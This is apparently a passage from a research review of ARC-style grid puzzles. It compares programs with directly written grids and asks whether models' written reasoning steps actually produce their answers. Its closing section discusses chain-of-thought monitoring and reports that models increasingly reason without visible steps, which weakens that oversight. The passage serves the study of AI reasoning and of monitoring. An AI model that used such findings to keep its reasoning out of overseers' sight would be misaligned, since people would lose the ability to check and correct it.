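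*ARCANA* (2026), which introduces another set of abstract puzzles, gives a similar reason for using code, namely that rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous or contradict themselves. It also acknowledges that some of its rules are hard to write as code.

If models mainly struggle to carry out the rule, writing it as a program should raise scores by itself. If they struggle to find the rule, programs should help mainly by letting a system try many rules and reject the bad ones.

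The best-known early result comes from *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), which had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each task. The prompt contained handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning and showed the grids both as pictures and in several text encodings. Greenblatt then took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o what each had produced on the demonstrations, and collected about 3,000 revised versions. He chose the answers by a vote among the programs that reproduced every demonstration. This method solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks with three answers allowed and 48% with two, while GPT-4o on its own solved about 9% of the public evaluation tasks.

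Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. Revision raised the score from 37% to 50%, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without it would have taken about 100,000 programs per task.

Using programs did not remove errors in carrying out rules, because GPT-4o often wrote code that was off by one cell. Some of the errors moved from the grid into the program, where the demonstrations could expose them. GPT-4o also read pictures badly and could not extract the colours from grids larger than 12×12. Greenblatt didn't run the method without the written reasoning, so the reasoning's contribution is unknown.

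Later systems needed far fewer attempts. Moghe and Chin put the cost of Greenblatt's method at around $400 per task and contrast it with two systems by Jeremy Berman. His 2024 system reached 53.6% at about $29 per task by repeatedly improving Python programs. His 2025 system reached 79.6% at $8.42 per task by improving rules written in English, but it used a stronger model, Grok-4, so the comparison doesn't show that English works better than code. The best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 without running any programs.

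### Two systems built on one cheap model

Moghe and Chin tested how much of this gain a cheap model could get from better organisation alone. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 30% of the 400 public evaluation tasks when it wrote steps in a single call, and 57.50% in the Explorer-Definer Pipeline, the simpler of their two multi-stage systems. In this pipeline, five copies of the model, called explorers, describe the patterns. Each finishes with a summary of about 4,000 tokens that contains a rule, a rough procedure and a statement of its confidence. Five more copies, called definers, each read the demonstrations and all five summaries and write a Python program. The system ranks the programs by how many demonstrations they reproduce, merges those that give the same test output, and submits the top two remaining outputs.

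The pipeline's weakness is that the definers can't get other ideas when all five summaries are wrong. The more elaborate Reflective Orchestrator lets them do so, and it solved 67.25%. After each failed program, a definer can revise it, give up or call two new explorers, which it may do up to three times. The loop also ends when a program reproduces every demonstration.

One of their experiments measures how much written steps help when a computer carries out the rule. Each definer can write notes in a scratchpad before it commits to a program. Removing the scratchpad lowered the pipeline's score from 57.50% to 51.75%, a loss of 5.75 points (95% interval 2.50 to 9.00), and cut the cost by about a third. The definers never wrote the test grid, so they could not have used the scratchpad to work it out cell by cell. The notes must have helped them choose a rule or write the code for it.

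The 5.75 points may understate the value of reasoning steps here, because the explorers kept their own scratchpads and the form definers use to submit their programs still had a field for reasoning.

### Too few candidate rules

Moghe and Chin argue that the pipeline lacked good candidate rules and was already good at choosing among the ones it had. The argument uses the five programs that the definers wrote for each task. Suppose *c* of *n* programs are right. The chance that *k* of them, drawn at random, include at least one right program is

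1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one draw this is simply *c*/*n*, and it averaged 46.40% over the 400 tasks.

If every task had the same 46.40% chance of success per program, five programs would include a right one on about 96% of tasks. The pipeline scored 57.50%, roughly 95% of the highest score any selection method could have reached, so the actual figure was about 60%. This suggests that the definers tended to solve a task most of the time or not at all. Perfect selection would have added only about three points, and any larger gain had to come from tasks on which all five programs were wrong.

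The orchestrator tested this diagnosis. It raised the score of a randomly drawn program by 9.81 points, to 56.21%, and the score with two answers by 9.75 points. If it had only chosen better among the same programs, the random draw would not have improved. The number of explorers also mattered more than the number of programs. With one explorer the pipeline never got above 45.5%, and with two it reached 52.75%.

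However, when the model produces no correct program for a task, it may still have found the rule and failed to turn it into code. Moghe and Chin did not sort the remaining failures by cause. They do report that about a quarter of the orchestrator's definers reached the step limit, after an average of four or five programs that failed to reproduce even one demonstration. This could reflect a missing idea or bad code.

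Carrying out the rule may now be a smaller part of the difficulty than it was in 2024. In Greenblatt's work that year, when careless code was common, revision raised GPT-4o's score by 13 points. Removing the repair step from the pipeline lowered its score by only 0.75 points. The two revision procedures differ a lot in scale, so this comparison is only suggestive.

One task shows how a system can fail even though its programs pass every check. The solver has to draw a border around a set of nested regions, and the hard part is working out how thick to make it. Under one rule, if the innermost region is a square, the border is as thick as the square's side, and otherwise it is one less than the region's shorter side. Under another, the thickness is the larger of the gap between the regions and the difference between their colour codes, with an exception for single cells.

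The shape rule and the arithmetic rule both give thicknesses of 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1 on the five demonstrations. On the test input, the shape rule gives the correct thickness, 4, while the arithmetic rule gives 5. All five definers in the pipeline wrote the arithmetic rule.

In the orchestrator, four definers did the same. The fifth flagged a possible problem and prompted its new explorers to check whether the shape of the inner region mattered, which led it to the right rule. Since the system merges programs with the same test output, the four wrong programs took only one of the two submissions, and the fifth program's answer took the other. The arithmetic rule resembles o3's unintended rules on ConceptARC because it subtracts colour codes, which mean nothing in the picture.

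### Programs against grids on ARC-AGI-2

Several things changed between the 30% and 57.50% results, including more descriptions, more attempts, exact execution and checks on the demonstrations. Moghe and Chin propose a cleaner experiment as future work, in which the final copies would read the same summaries but write a grid instead of a program.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, ran a related comparison on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reasons before it answers. In one condition, the model wrote 12 output grids for each test input, and a vote picked the two to submit. In the others, it wrote up to 16 programs per task, and the system submitted the outputs of those that reproduced the most demonstrations. Some of these conditions also used an automatic search that altered and recombined the programs.

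The model solved 93 of the 120 tasks by writing grids and 68 with the best program method, where a task counted as solved only if every test input was right. Finding a program that fit the demonstrations was rarely the problem, since at least one program reproduced all of them on 106 tasks. Of the 28 tasks that the model solved only by writing grids, 27 had such a program, but it gave the wrong answer on the test.

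The tasks that only the grid condition solved had larger inputs than the tasks that both methods solved, with a median of 456 cells compared with 316. Exact execution should matter most on large grids, where a model has more chances to miswrite a cell, so writing out the cells can't have been the main difficulty for this model. A program also has to handle cases that don't appear in the demonstrations, whereas a model that writes the grid can use its judgement when it meets one.

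The comparison somewhat favours the grids, which got 16.7 model calls per task, more than any program condition. The main program conditions also steered the model towards a special set of 91 grid functions. Ordinary Python did better, and including it cut the number of tasks that only grids solved from 28 to 21. But a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed a wider gap of more than 30 tasks at every budget.

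Choosing among programs also mattered more here than in the pipeline. With 16 programs per task, at least one was correct on 71 or 72 tasks, and the system submitted a correct one on 61 to 64.

These results fit with the gains from programs on ARC-AGI-1 if the benefit depends on how well a model can search in its own reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking mode off gained a lot from a system that proposed and tested rules for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash may already do much of this in its own reasoning, so it gains less from the check and is held back by having to express its rule as code. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

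### Measuring each part with and without steps

For text puzzles, the evidence is fairly strong that current reasoning models fail mainly at finding the intended rule. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule, they carried it out correctly about 95% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better when it produced the output grids itself than when it wrote programs for a computer to run, even though the computer ran them without error. The simple view that models fail mainly at carrying out the rule therefore does not describe these models well. It may still describe older or weaker models, such as GPT-4o, and tasks with very long rules, which ConceptARC mostly avoids.

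When puzzles are shown as pictures, models often fail to carry out the rule, mostly because they misread the picture. This evidence comes from models of 2025 and earlier, so newer models may have improved.

None of this shows which part written steps improve. A model's score can be written as

*f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *g*,

where *f* is the share of tasks on which it finds the intended rule, *c* is the share of those it carries out correctly, and *g* is the share of the other tasks that it gets right anyway. For o3 on text with Python, *f* was 57%, *c* was 96% and *g* was 48%, which gives its 75.6%. Written steps could raise a score through any of the three. The 14.5 points that DeepSeek V3.2 gained from a reasoning field could therefore have come from better rules, better execution or more lucky matches.

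Measuring *c* is easy. A researcher would give the model the intended rule in words and compare its grids with and without a reasoning field. Measuring *f* without written steps is harder, because stating the rule is itself a written step. The researcher would have to infer the model's rule from its answers to many test inputs, chosen so that the intended rule and its likely alternatives produce different grids.

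The ConceptARC-100 puzzles, with ten test inputs each, come close to this. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes another possible source, a set of 12,000 rules stored as programs. Its generator produces six input-output pairs for each rule and checks that they identify that rule. With such puzzles, one could test DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 in both conditions. If the calculation view is right, steps should raise *c*, mostly on long rules. If the training view is right, steps should raise *f* for V3.2 but not for V3. If steps disturb pattern matching, *f* should fall for V3.

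## Whether the written steps produce the answer

The four views also disagree about whether a model's answer comes from the steps it writes. On the calculation view, it does, at least on long problems. On the view that written steps disturb pattern matching, some answers still come from an implicit process that bypasses the steps. On the misreading view, the answer follows the steps even when they describe the wrong grid. On the training view, a reasoning model builds on its sound steps and abandons the others.

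If a model would write the same grid whatever steps came before it, then in every comparison so far, a gain from chain-of-thought prompting would have to come from something other than the reasoning in the text, and a loss would not show that the model reasons badly. Reading the steps to check the model would also reveal little about how it reached its answer.

### A bar that should have shifted right

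Galanti and Baron published two of Mixtral's replies to the chain-of-thought prompt, both with correct grids. One is for the moving bar. Mixtral wrote that a row of zeros stays as it is, and that in any other row the coloured cells shift one place to the right. Here are the test input, the grid that this rule gives, and the grid that Mixtral submitted:

```
test input    rule applied    Mixtral's grid
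2 0 0         0 2 0           0 0 0
2 0 0         0 2 0           2 0 0
0 0 0         0 0 0           2 0 0
```

Mixtral applied its rule correctly in writing, working out that the first two rows become `0 2 0` and the third stays the same. It then gave a grid with the bar moved down, which is the right answer but contradicts all three lines of working. The rule itself was wrong, because in one of the demonstrations a bar that fills the whole top row moves to the middle row.

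Mixtral wrote the output grid twice, once before the row-by-row working and once after it. The working can't have produced the first copy, and the second copy repeats the first instead of the rows Mixtral had just worked out. The grid most likely came from the demonstrations, which were still in the prompt. Mixtral also solved this task without any worked example, so it could evidently produce the answer directly.

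The other reply is for a task with a grid of 6s and 7s, in which every 6 becomes a 2 and every 7 stays the same. Mixtral stated this rule, but added that each pair 67 becomes 72 and each pair 76 becomes 27, which contradicts it. The top row of the test input is 6 7 7 6, which becomes 2 7 7 2 under the single-cell rule and 7 2 2 7 under the pair rules. Mixtral wrote 2 7 7 2, and its other rows also fit the single-cell rule. It is unclear from the reply alone whether Mixtral followed the single-cell rule and ignored the pair rules, or used none of its written steps.

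Two replies can't show how often a model departs from a wrong rule it has written, and these two come from a sample of correct answers only. Mixtral had three tries at each task. If it had followed its shift-right rule on one try, the grid would have been wrong and that reply would not have been published as a correct answer. Looking only at successes makes departures from a wrong rule seem more common than they are.

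The same caution applies to GPT-4's steps in 2023. Of the 13 tasks it solved from grids with the best encoding, Xu and colleagues found correct reasoning for only three. Seven had no written steps, so those answers did not depend on any, and the other three had wrong steps. Six explanations are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 gives wrong steps with a correct answer.

### Wrong rules, unintended rules and ignored rules

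A model that gives a wrong explanation with a correct grid hasn't necessarily ignored the explanation. Four possible replies to the moving-bar task show why. As before, one demonstration moves a horizontal bar from the middle row to the bottom, and the other moves it from the top row to the middle.

| Rule the model writes | Fits the demonstrations? | Grid the rule gives | Grid the model submits |
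|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured cells shift right | no | wrong | right |
| The grid turns upside down | no | right | right |
| Every row moves down one, and the bottom row goes to the top | yes | right | right |
| Shapes move down one row | yes | right | wrong |

Mixtral's reply is the case in the top row, where the grid cannot have come from the rule. A model that flips the grid, by contrast, may have followed its wrong rule exactly. A hand count of wrong explanations, like the one for GPT-4, includes both cases. To separate them, a reader has to apply the stated rule to the test input and compare the result with the submitted grid, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

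The rule that moves the bottom row to the top is unintended, but it fits both demonstrations and would fail only on an input with something in the bottom row. Beger and colleagues recorded a similar case from Claude Sonnet 4, on a task whose solution is the middle colour of a row. Claude's rule, which gave the right grid, was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Such a rule is evidence about what the model understood, but it doesn't show whether the model used it to produce the answer.

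In the last case the model states the right rule and submits a wrong grid. It may have ignored the rule or slipped while applying it. The size and kind of the error help distinguish the two, since one wrong cell in a large grid looks like a slip. Zhang found a clear example of slipping in questions about which of two shapes is in front. After writing a true relation, models answered wrongly 2.4% of the time when the question restated that relation and 29.5% when the question reversed it. The models were using the relation they had written, but often failed to reverse it.

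### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Agreement between the steps and the answer is also weak evidence that the steps produced the answer, because a model could settle on a grid and then write a rule that fits it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) therefore separates two definitions of faithful reasoning. The weaker one requires the steps and the answer to be correct, and the stronger one also requires the answer to change when a researcher changes the steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses written steps as evidence run the same test, by altering a step that matters and checking whether the final answer changes in a predictable way.

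There are three ways to do this, and each can mislead.

In the moving bar example, a researcher could change "down" to "right" in the model's reasoning, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the bar ends up further right, the answer follows the steps. If it ends up lower, the model either ignored the edit or checked it against the demonstrations and rejected it. An edit that is consistent with the demonstrations avoids this ambiguity. For example, the researcher could insert the rule that sends the bottom row to the top, and use a test input whose bottom row is coloured.

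A researcher can also cut the steps short and ask for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as it does after all the steps, it didn't need the later sentences, though it may still have needed the first.

The last option is to replace the steps with others, but borrowed steps may give away the answer. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested this on 50 photographs with a Qwen2.5 model. The model answered 30 correctly when given a full rationale it had written earlier, and 38 when given only its saved answer, without the reasoning. In the second case it adopted the suggested answer all 50 times, including when that answer was wrong. An improvement from borrowed steps may therefore come entirely from the answer they contain. Zhang avoided this problem by deleting the conclusion before holding a model's steps fixed, and Zheng and colleagues also deleted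 it when they moved the steps to the top of the prompt.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the editing test on a large scale, though on text questions. They took problems that a model had already answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, their main model, produced 21,238 such continuations. The table shows how often, in percent, each model then gave a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

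| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma solved 86.5% of the GSM8K problems without interference, and it nearly always reached the right answer on them despite the planted error, usually without mentioning it. The error carried through to the answer more often on questions that were harder for the model. The kind of corruption mattered little by comparison. The same numerical edits misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on long arithmetic expressions.

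In the tested task closest to grid puzzles, the model names a shape from drawing commands written as text. Gemma followed the corrupted step in 96.8% of cases on this task, but that figure is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of the BIG-Bench Hard replies that a simple scoring rule had counted as following the error, and they agreed with only 60% of the labels. The mistakes came from tasks whose answers are words or option letters, as they are in the shape task. In a random sample from all of BIG-Bench Hard, the checkers put the rate of following the error at 24%, compared with 44% by the study's own labels. The checkers' rate was still higher than the rates on the easier sets.

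DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, was misled much less often than the other two on the harder sets. That fits the training view, since a model that checks its steps should detect a bad one. But it initially solved only 20.2% of BIG-Bench Hard, and the test includes only questions that a model first got right, so its sample there may be unusual.

If the pattern holds for ARC, it would explain Mixtral's reply. The few puzzles that a weak model solves are easy for that model, and on easy problems the answer depends little on the written steps. On harder puzzles the model would follow its wrong rule to a wrong grid, so a study of correct answers would leave these cases out.

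### Tests on mazes and pictures

No published study seems to have edited, cut or replaced a model's written steps on ARC tasks. In the nearest experiment on grids, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30×30 grid. The written steps were a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it visits and their distances. Because the format is exact, a program could check every step.

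Some models trained on mazes, each paired with a record of a search through that maze. Others trained on mazes paired with the search record from an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path through the maze they were given. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the kind it trained on. Steps count as valid only if the whole record is a correct search.

| Steps in the training data | Corridor mazes solved (%) | Solved with valid steps (% of those) | Cave-like mazes solved (%) | Solved with valid steps (% of those) |
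|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | — | — | — |
| From the same maze | 79.9 | 97.7 | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| From another maze | 83.3 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 |

Models that wrote steps about the wrong maze solved eight times as many corridor mazes as models that wrote no steps, even though those steps contained nothing about the route. Written steps can therefore improve results without containing any relevant reasoning. It is less clear how, but each extra token gives the transformer another pass, and training may have taught these models to do useful computation during those passes whatever the token is. Wei and colleagues found that writing dots did not improve a model's arithmetic, but that model had no such training.

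Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content. When they mixed the two kinds of training data, a small share of mismatched records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the mismatched share approached 100%.

The experiment varied the training data but did not alter the steps that a trained model wrote, which limits what it can show about whether those steps produce the answer. A model trained on correct records may well rely on the ones it writes, and the 97.7% in the table is compatible with that. It is also compatible with a model that finds the path separately and writes a good record because it was trained to.

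Another of their results fits poorly with the training view. They also trained the models by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The cave-maze model that had learned from correct records then found correct paths 89.1% of the time, up from 56.2%, but the share of those paths that came with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. These models have about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, so large language models may behave differently, although a version of the test on the pretrained Qwen3 8B gave largely similar results.

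Tests with pictures suggest that the written steps do affect the answer. As described earlier, Zhang's open models followed their own text even when the picture changed. Zhang also replaced the first spatial claim in each model's steps with the true one. Five of the six models then scored 14.3 to 34.9 points higher than when they answered directly. Molmo-7B-D scored 12.3 points lower, which fits its tendency to draw wrong conclusions from true statements.

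Some newer models reason partly in images, and the evidence on them is divided. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested two models that mix text with pictures. Altering the pictures appeared to have little effect, so the models seemed to rely on the text. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) examined models that generate images or video as they work through a task. Deleting the text between stages, or reversing it by changing "left" to "right", only partly disrupted the reasoning, and the intermediate images appeared to matter more. A model may depend mostly on the medium it answers in, whether words or pictures.

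Reading a model's steps without altering them can't show whether they led to the answer. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 293 failed attempts at visual CAPTCHA puzzles by three models that write long reasoning. In 68% of the attempts, the mistaken belief behind the failure appeared within the first two steps, when the typical attempt had used only 18% of its reasoning tokens, and the models mostly defended it in the later text. The early sentence may have misled the reasoning after it, as in Zhang's experiments, or it may have only recorded a misjudgment of the picture that the model made before it began writing. Telling these apart would require editing that sentence. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) plants errors in worked solutions to visual puzzles, but it asks models to find the error, which measures how well they check a solution, not whether their own answers depend on the steps they write.

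### Agreement in recent reasoning models

Replies like Mixtral's have become rare. When Beger and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stated rule matched the submitted grid more than 90% of the time, a figure that includes wrong grids. A wrong grid that matches a wrong rule is better evidence that the two share an origin, because a correct rule and a correct grid may match only because both are correct.

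The grid may not have come from the stated rule. The three models reasoned privately, then returned the rule and the grid together. The private reasoning could have produced both, or the model could have settled on a grid first and then chosen a rule to fit it. Beger and colleagues treat the rules as reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning, which is fair for judging what the models understood but doesn't show that changing the rule would change the grid.

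Stronger evidence that models depend on their written steps comes from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher once the software around it stopped deleting its private reasoning after each move. This was in effect an unplanned test of removing a model's reasoning. Deleting the reasoning partway through a single ARC puzzle, with the demonstrations still visible, could show whether a model depends on its steps there too.

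### Checking a model by reading its steps

Many developers rely on written reasoning as a safeguard, with a person or a second model checking the steps for errors or bad intentions before the answer takes effect. This works only to the extent that the steps reflect how the model produced the answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that this safeguard is weakening. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, says several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are declining. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are declining faster than AISI had expected.

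凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes findings on how difficult a maths problem models can solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take an estimated six minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Since developers keep improving that initial training, the researchers expect the trend to continue and reading a model's steps to become a less reliable check.

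A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still rely on written steps when it has room for them. But overseers can no longer assume that a problem this hard required written steps. Jia and Mu's results add to the difficulty. On problems that are easy for a model, the steps may not affect the answer, so error-free steps offer little reassurance and an error may be a false alarm. On hard problems the steps do affect the answer, but a monitor has to catch a mistake before the model builds on it. As models become able to do more without writing, more problems fall into the easy group.

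With ARC puzzles, unlike most real tasks, a reader can turn the model's stated rule into a program, run it on the test input and several new inputs, and compare the results with the model's own grids. This would have revealed the mismatch in Mixtral's reply. It would not detect a model that finds its grids one way and then writes a rule that fits them all, so the editing test is still worth running.
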